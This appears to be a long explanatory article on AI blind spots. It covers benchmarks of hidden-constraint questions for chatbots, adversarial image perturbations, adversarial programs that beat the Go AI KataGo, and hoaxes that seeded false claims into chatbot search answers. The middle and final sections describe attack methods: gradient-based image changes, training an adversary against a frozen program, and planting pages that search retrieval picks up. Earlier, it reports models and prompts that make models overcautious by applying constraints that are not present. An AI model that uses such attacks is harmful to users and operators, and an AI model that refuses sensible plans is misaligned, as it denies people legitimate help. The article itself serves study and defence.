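The need for the car affected Qwen3-4B most. Its shift of −10.1 multiplies the odds of driving by about 24,000, but it began with such a strong preference for walking that it was still wrong at 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B shifted only a quarter as far, but it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the small shift was enough to change its answer to driving. Counting only right answers would therefore suggest that the need for the car affected GPT-OSS-120B but not Qwen3-4B.

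A model whose score changes with distance still gives the right answer as long as the score stays on the right side of zero. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed, the scores changed, but five of the six models tested made the right choice at every price. Such changes are a problem when the score is close to zero. GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten trials, although it favoured driving in every wording Li and colleagues tried. The two tests used different distances and wordings, and Wunderlich also asked for a reason, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Li and colleagues also read the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so their curves show which answer a model favoured at first, and reasoning might correct it.

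### Pairs of questions that differ by one fact

Many commercial models only return text, so Li and colleagues also built CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions that any model can answer. One version of each question contains a hidden constraint, and the other removes it with a small edit. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that isn't. Five people judged each version. A pair qualified only if at least four agreed on the better choice in each version and the edit reversed that choice. Ten models then answered every question seven times in July 2026.

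Let *pA* be how often a model chooses the option that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let *pR* be how often it still chooses that option after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

It is 1 for a model that always makes the right choice and 0 for one that takes no notice of the constraint. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on the two versions, which works out as

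B = (1 + S)/2

A model that always answers "drive" has a *pA* and a *pR* of 1. It would score 100% on a test with only trap questions, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

| | pA | pR | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
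| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would come first on the trap questions alone. But when a constraint was removed, it still acted on it 18% of the time. Its selectivity was therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 1.82/2 = 0.91, which puts it fourth. GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error more often, and its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters missed a few constraints that Claude Opus 4.6 caught but rarely applied one needlessly, so their selectivity was higher, at about 0.87. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters. The raters' score is probably too high, however, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions and discarded those on which people disagreed.

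A little algebra shows how much a test with only trap questions overstates a model's performance:

pA − B = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

The first term in the brackets is how often the model applies a constraint that isn't there, and the second is how often it misses a real one. A score based only on trap questions is therefore too high for any model that makes the first error more often than the second. All ten models did, and their trap-only scores were between 4 and 11 percentage points too high. The human raters' trap-only score would also be too high, by about 3 points.

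Balanced accuracy weights the two errors equally, which won't suit every purpose. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card only wastes a little petrol. If missing a constraint is the worse mistake, a user might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to a more selective model that occasionally misses one.

The same bias can affect grading. Li and colleagues removed the original constraint from questions, then had GPT-5.4 grade answers to them with a description of that constraint in view. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response being graded, it made no mistakes.

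The car-wash question involves the hardest kind of constraint for the ten models, that an object has to be at the destination. They respected such constraints 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind, such as a shop being closed or not offering the service. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models haven't solved the problem, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on this kind of constraint. However, there were only 16 such scenarios, and both models may have seen discussions of the viral question in training. On HOB, a larger set of 500 prompts with free-form answers, Claude scored 80.6% on such constraints and Gemini scored 91.1%.

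In 19 of HOB's scenarios, Li and colleagues weakened the distracting detail in steps, and the average accuracy of 14 models rose from 70.0% to 84.3%. In CORE-100, they added the missing fact to the prompt, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy when the constraint applied rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length made no difference, so the extra words alone can't explain the gain. The weaker models could use the fact when it was given, but they often failed to supply it themselves.

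### Requests that nobody could carry out

One of the two options in the car-wash question works, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests that are impossible to fulfil. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 of them, each with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, carrying at most 8 kilograms per trip, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks how many trips are needed and what the total cost will be. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel. To pass, a model had to identify the problem and decline to plan the job.

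Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of requests. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, so later models from the same companies may score differently.

These figures are very weak evidence of how often a model would fail on ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues selected items that caused failures. They had a pool of four strong models attempt each draft. When one of these models spotted the problem in a well-written draft, a language model rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. A draft could enter the benchmark if it sounded natural enough and caused a failure that usually recurred in five repeat runs. The pool included the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so this process tended to collect items that were hard for them. Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap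 is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

The scoring is also strict. A model failed if it pointed out the impossibility but did the calculation anyway, which Claude Opus 4.7 did on 13.5% of the items and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did on 44.0%. If these items are added to the ones they passed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem early in 68% of cases and GLM-5.1 in 71%, although GLM-5.1's official score was only 27.1%. Some of these failures may be fairly harmless, since a user who has read that a funnel can't hold sand is unlikely to be misled by the arithmetic that follows.

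Wu and colleagues retested four models on these cases, where a model had recognised the problem and complied anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the underlying claim was physically possible. All four models answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense and that the way the task is framed suppresses it. However, they only retested cases in which the model had already shown that it could identify the problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models also had the relevant knowledge when they never raised an objection. Every retested case also involved something impossible, so a model that was simply inclined to say "no" would have done well too.

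Four models have scores on both SaliTrap and CORE-100, and their rankings on the two tests differ greatly. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap, the lowest score of the four. GPT-5.4, the least selective of the four, avoided 41.2%. Choosing the better of two options and telling a user that their plan can't work may be different skills, or the difference in rankings may come from how Wu and colleagues selected their items.

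### Instructions that bring out the missing fact

If a model can give the missing fact when asked directly, a better prompt might get it to use that fact. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the distance to 100 metres and asking the car-wash question 20 times under each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. But when Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected its answer 95% of the time.

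Telling the model about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised its score to 30%. The score rose to 85% with STAR, a template borrowed from job interviews that had the model write under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result before reaching a conclusion. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had centred the task on the person. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a model that starts by writing that the car must get to the car wash has that fact in its input when it reaches its conclusion.

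The template's benefit didn't carry over to a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template alone, the model was right in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a second run. Jo then tested the template inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from InterviewMate, Jo's own interview-coaching system. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 30% with another.

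Jo thinks the cause is an instruction to "lead with specifics", which encourages the model to answer before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", filled in the template, and then recommended driving because the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, and either instruction could have lowered the score. Jo also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the model may not have needed it to answer correctly. Both studies used only one question.

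They also lack a version of the question in which walking is the right answer, so they can't show whether the template made the model better at noticing what the task required, as its descriptions of the task suggest, or just more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on both versions of their questions. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity score by 0.04, the only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The prompts had limited room to help, since all four models already respected at least 87% of the constraints that applied.

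Some prompts made models overcautious. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list the necessary conditions, it caught almost no additional constraints but became 5 percentage points more likely to apply constraints that didn't exist. The same prompt had appeared to raise its score by 9 points on HOB, where most questions had a constraint. When another prompt told the models to imagine that the most conspicuous resource in the question was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 became 31 points more likely to apply nonexistent constraints.

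Wu and colleagues found much larger gains on SaliTrap, where an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4%. But SaliTrap contains only impossible requests, so a model that rejected every request as unworkable would get full marks. To find out whether the instruction helps, researchers would also have to test it on sensible plans and count how many GLM-5.1 rejects.

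## How a deliberate search finds blind spots in very strong systems

In the rewording experiments, researchers mostly decided in advance which changes to make. An attacker can instead try a change, see how the system responds and use that to choose the next one. Searches of this kind have found pictures that image classifiers mislabel and strategies that beat Go programs much stronger than any professional player.

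### Image changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a particular wrong label. Let *x* be the picture, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, let *r* be the change and let *l* be the wrong label. Finding the smallest *r* exactly is too hard, so they approximated it by minimising

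c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is the training penalty for not answering *l*, and *c* sets how heavily the search penalises large changes.

The search uses the same method as training, but changes the picture's pixels instead of the system's weights. A program calculates the gradient, which is how much the penalty would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. The result is an adversarial input, one that somebody has chosen or constructed to make a system fail.

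Szegedy and colleagues found a small change that caused an error for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered pictures as ostriches, although they looked the same as the originals. Random changes caused far fewer errors. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images, while deliberate changes about a fifth of that size caused errors on all of them.

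*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that even linear classifiers have this problem, and a linear classifier makes it easy to see why. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

ε Σ|wᵢ|

If *n* input values each change by ε, all in the directions that push the score the same way, and every weight has size *w*, the score moves by *n*ε*w*. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √*n* ε*w*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. Someone who tested the classifier with random noise would have almost no chance of finding the deliberate change.

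An attacker doesn't always need access to the network they want to fool. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, then fed them to another with fewer units per layer. The second network misread 20% of them.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs during training and teach the network to answer them correctly. For each picture with the right label *y*, training then minimises

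max loss(x + r, y), over changes r that move no pixel value by more than ε

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 networks that researchers had defended in this way up to 2024. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 30 defended networks averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack, with ε at 4/255. The most robust network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.3% under attack, with ε at 8/255. That is a big improvement on networks that failed every time, but the defended ImageNet networks got 8.5 percentage points fewer unaltered pictures right, on average, than networks of the same design with ordinary training.

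Accuracy scores under attack are also upper limits, since a better search may find more failures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ImageNet network kept 48.4% accuracy under a common attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of four attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of such classifiers, describes a cycle in which researchers defend against known attacks and somebody then finds a new one. An attacker, including anyone who plants text for an AI agent to read, needs only one undefended route.

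Perhaps these classifiers were just not good enough. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect programs that play the board game Go to be more robust. They play far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well.

### How KataGo chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures that group and removes its stones from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

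KataGo is an open-source program by David Wu, who released it in 2019. It contains a neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to look ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly follows a line of moves to a position it hasn't yet examined, has the network evaluate that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is a visit. In the standard version of the search, the program picks at each step the move with the largest value of

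Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

*Q* is the average value the search has found after that move, *P* is the policy head's probability for it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore concentrates on moves that have worked out well so far and on moves with a high policy probability but few visits. Both *Q* and *P* depend on the network, so if the network misevaluates a kind of position, the search can correct the mistake only by looking far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

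KataGo's network learns from games it plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy head to imitate the moves the search preferred and the value head to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training examples. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest network of 2022 was already much better than the best human players when it used 4,096 visits per move.

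### An opponent that can beat KataGo and little else

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It has the same kind of network and search, but it learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When its search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it takes a move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The attacker therefore must be able to run KataGo but doesn't need to see its weights.

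A new adversary program would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against an early version of KataGo that played without search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took only 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor). Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

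Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack, which was much harder to fix. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures all of it. KataGo could easily prevent this by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no means of escape. But its value head typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

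With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The adversary's search wrongly treated him as KataGo, though the researchers expect it would have lost anyway.

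The rewording experiments left open whether people would have made the same mistakes, but in Go they clearly would not. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if there is no point in its task where a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can save the ring virtually every time.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. He also beat it after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other players have since used the attack against several other top Go programs.

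An ordinary match gives a sense of how large that handicap is. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, put the value of two stones at about 18 points and quoted Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin had studied KataGo for months, and he relied on calm, territorial play in the deciding game. He said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with two stones.

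### Three ways to defend KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the latest network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

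Tseng and colleagues attacked the network of December 2023, which had received a year of this training. They started from an early copy of the adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it learned the gift attack instead. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then needs to capture one back. The adversary arranges the board so that recapturing would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively captured survives. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move.

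Wu then added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic adversary, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

Hand-made positions only cover attacks that somebody has already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues also automated the search for attacks. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. When KataGo trained, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary. But the next adversary usually succeeded with a variation that hardly matters to a human defender, such as a different position for the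 ring or a smaller group inside it.

They then tested the defended network against an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It found the atari attack, another kind of cyclic attack. Stones are in atari when the opponent can capture them on the next move. This adversary leaves many stones in atari while KataGo builds a long ring. KataGo then fills the last liberty of its own group, when it could safely have played almost anywhere else. The attack won 81% of games at 512 visits, with under 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended network.

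That percentage makes the attack look slightly less demanding than it was, because most of the defended network's computing had gone into learning ordinary Go. But the nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the attack still took only 1,401, roughly a fifth of that.

The remaining defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, and it might fail to recognise a ring that stretches across much of the board. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. It won two of its three games against professionals. But a cyclic adversary that they trained further against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary, with no extra training, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

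The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the network it attacked.

| Network attacked | Attack | With less search | With more search | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
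| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | – | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Later cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024, more positions | Large-ring cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Further-trained cyclic | – | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

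The transformer is the exception in the last column because it had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with tens of thousands for the other networks, so it is a less thorough test of whether changing the architecture can help.

### Why playing against itself didn't remove the weakness

In theory, self-play could produce a program without such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical self-play can fail to reach one in games where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The novice, the adversary and KataGo form such a loop, although some researchers had argued that real games such as Go contain fewer of these loops as players get stronger.

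Self-play also determines which positions the network learns from. KataGo's value head becomes accurate on average over those positions, which rarely include large rings. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' work, Wu explained that fights between large groups come in an enormous number of forms. Self-play covers the ordinary ones reasonably well, but cyclic groups are too rare for the network to learn them properly, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. He expects each adversary to find one or two of the many resulting flaws, more or less by chance, and then stop searching.

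His account of the gift attack is similar. The shape on the board is common and usually harmless, and the superko rule almost never affects which move is best. He found that the network's predictions for these positions didn't change with the version of the superko rule, even though the rule decided the outcome.

An earlier comment in *Go has been un-solved* attributed the flaw partly to scarce data and partly to the convolutional network. The network may have learned a simple rule that passes counts of liberties from stone to stone, which would work in more than 99.9% of cases. In a ring of stones, the counts could return to where they started and be added twice. The comment gave this explanation an over 70% chance of being broadly right. The transformer's defeat weakens the part about convolutional networks but not the part about scarce data.

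Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot. KataGo trains only against copies of itself, which have the same strength and evaluate positions in the same way, and this may discourage exploration. If neither copy evaluates a ring as in danger, neither will try to capture it, the ring will survive, and the result of the game will seem to confirm the evaluation. More games of the same kind could make KataGo stronger at everything else without exposing the error. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a Go program of comparable strength that learned in some other way.

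Research on smaller games supports the same conclusion. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument that programs of this type can become "champions" without becoming "experts", meaning they win consistently without learning perfect play. It also cites evidence that self-play trains programs poorly for positions deep in the game if it always starts from the opening position.

### How much harder the attacks became

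KataGo did learn to beat every fixed attack it trained against. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. An attacker who can't keep training against the latest version may therefore have little chance. But a defender who wants to be ready for new attacks also needs the computing power to find them.

More search also helped, though not equally against every attack. The atari attack's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and stayed there despite further training. The gift attack also weakened with more search. Wu attributes this to the mistake being only two or three moves deep, so the search soon reaches its consequences. The capture of a large ring lies much further ahead, which would explain why the large-ring attack still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

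Changing the network's design may help more than the transformer result suggests. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, and the original cyclic adversary's average success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that adversary had not trained against the new network. KataGo's hand-made positions also worked well as a defence against the original adversary, but failed once researchers trained the adversary further.

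Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust Go program may still be possible. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, and training the program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly supports the idea of population training with experiments on another two-player game. Programs trained with a population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but an adversary trained against each of them eventually won more than half its games. Another suggestion is to keep updating the program while it is under attack, since all the successful adversaries practised on a frozen copy.

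After these experiments, KataGo's developers announced on its training site in August 2026 that they were switching self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of the new networks yet. Their ratings come entirely from games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

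## False claims that systems accept from web pages and users

Beating KataGo took a specially trained program and, in most cases, a lot of computing power. Getting a chatbot to repeat a false claim can take a single web page. Somebody publishes the claim where the chatbot's search will find it, or a user makes it during the conversation and keeps insisting on it. (Text that gives a system orders instead of false facts is a separate problem.)

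### How a chatbot turns web pages into an answer

In a typical chatbot with search, the model first turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and a program picks out the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer. One common way to match passages is to represent the question and each passage as lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and rank the passages by

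(q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This score is close to 1 when a passage is about the same thing as the question, whether or not the passage is true. Search engines also weigh a site's reputation, but that helps little when no reputable site covers the subject.

Suppose a topic has *h* honest pages, an attacker adds *m* false ones, and the search treats them all alike. The attacker's expected share of the results is

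m / (h + m)

When something is invented, such as a fake disease, a false page about it usually makes up all of the results, because nobody publishes a page to say that a disease nobody has heard of doesn't exist. If there were also 999 accurate pages, the false one would make up only 0.1% of the results.

The chatbot also removes some of the signs that would make a reader suspicious. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* points out that a search engine shows a list of links, while a chatbot merges information from several pages into a recommendation. A reader who opens a page can see that its author ranked himself first and may be biased, but the same ranking may look like an established fact in a chatbot's answer.

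### A hot-dog title that nobody won

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily AI systems accept false claims from a web page. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim. Only Anthropic's Claude didn't, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). This single test is too little evidence to conclude that Claude is generally harder to fool.

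Germain had almost no competition on the topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data on searches for it showed a flat line. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself champion, the chatbot still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested this was mainly because several pages now carried his claim, including his BBC article, which said it was untrue. If he is right, exposing a false claim can strengthen it, because the exposé is another page that contains it.

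Germain said Google and OpenAI had told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. But during the same interview, the presenter searched Google for the best traffic police at Hula-Hooping, a second topic Germain had made up. The AI Overview described the invented officers as real, including one who supposedly kept three hoops spinning while directing traffic.

Businesses use the method too. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT, when asked to find the best product of some kind, relied about 44% of the time on a blog post where a company ranked itself first. He also found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. He says chatbots are good at questions on which a huge number of sources agree, such as what Plato's main ideas were, but advises against relying on them for product recommendations or recent news.

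### An eye disease that doesn't exist

In a more serious case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania in 2024 to show her students how information on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. The disease supposedly gave people sore, pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts about it, then two papers on a preprint server, a site where scientists post work without peer review.

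The researcher explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, had a name that translates roughly as "lying loser" and worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section said that the paper and its 50 participants were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise and listed funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also a clue, since doctors use "mania" for a psychiatric condition and would not use it for an eye complaint.

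Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots described the invented disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name. Such a question has a false premise, like the arithmetic problems about taking 14 apples out of a box of 10, and it leads the search straight to the fake pages. Others came from questions about symptoms, which is more worrying because the user hadn't mentioned the disease. But when Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned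 spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

Copilot may have accepted the claim without the fake papers. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, and the first paper didn't appear until 26 April. If the date of the answer is right, only the blog posts were online at the time. Copilot also more likely found the claim through live search than in its training data, because developers usually take months to train and release a model, and the first blog post was only about four weeks old. Osmanovic Thunström, however, stresses training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models.

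The papers' medical style may have made later answers worse. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School said that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. Search may also have left out the jokes, because a question about eyelids matches the passage on symptoms much better than the acknowledgements, which mention the Starship Enterprise. This possible explanation wouldn't apply to a model that had the whole paper in its training data.

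The fake papers also fooled some scientists. A peer-reviewed article in the journal *Cureus* cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that appearing in a reviewed journal made the disease look more credible to language models. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026.

OpenAI responded that its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones. Google said the answers had come from older models and that its tools encourage people to check sensitive information with professionals. There is some evidence of improvement. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* cites a *Nature* report that in March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up or a fringe disease, although Perplexity still described it as emerging. In April, Straight Arrow News tried Gemini, Claude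 and ChatGPT. None of them mentioned the disease when asked about sore eyes or dark circles, and all three said it wasn't real when asked directly. But *Nature* had publicised the hoax by then, so a search would have found pages that exposed it. The chatbots repeated that correction, but they might still accept a new invented disease.

### Fake shops

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, ran a larger test in September 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. Podqi analysed 2,265 answers per service, or three per question for each brand, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). Perplexity included a website that Podqi considered risky in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

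"Risky" covers more than fraud. Podqi checked 4,437 domains and flagged 718, of which 351 were suspected fakes. The other 367 were dead addresses that somebody could later buy and turn into a fake shop. An answer counted as risky even if the chatbot warned the user about the site. So Perplexity's 15% figure is well short of proof that it sends shoppers to fraudsters that often.

The chatbots warned users in only 9% of the answers that included a risky site. They presented the site as a place to shop in 57% and listed it without comment in 34%. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its affected answers and Perplexity in 2%. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) reports that Perplexity once called the wrong page the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and recommended it as the best starting point for authentic goods.

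The pattern fits the idea that topics with few honest pages are easy to capture. Answers about large brands contained risky sites about half as often as the others. When Podqi asked about a brand's regional websites, 16% of answers contained risky sites, the highest rate for any type of question, compared with 6% when it asked where to buy. About 40 of the brands for which the regional question produced risky sites had no regional shops. If a brand has no French website, the pages that best match a question about one may well be fakes. Clubic reports that 36% of the risky sites in these answers had a country ending or a region's name in their address, so a shopper could easily mistake them for real local branches.

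Podqi has a commercial interest in the results, and one of the brands it tested, Madhappy, is a client. It wrote the questions and chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary shoppers see such sites. It also used different AI models to classify the websites in its two rounds of testing.

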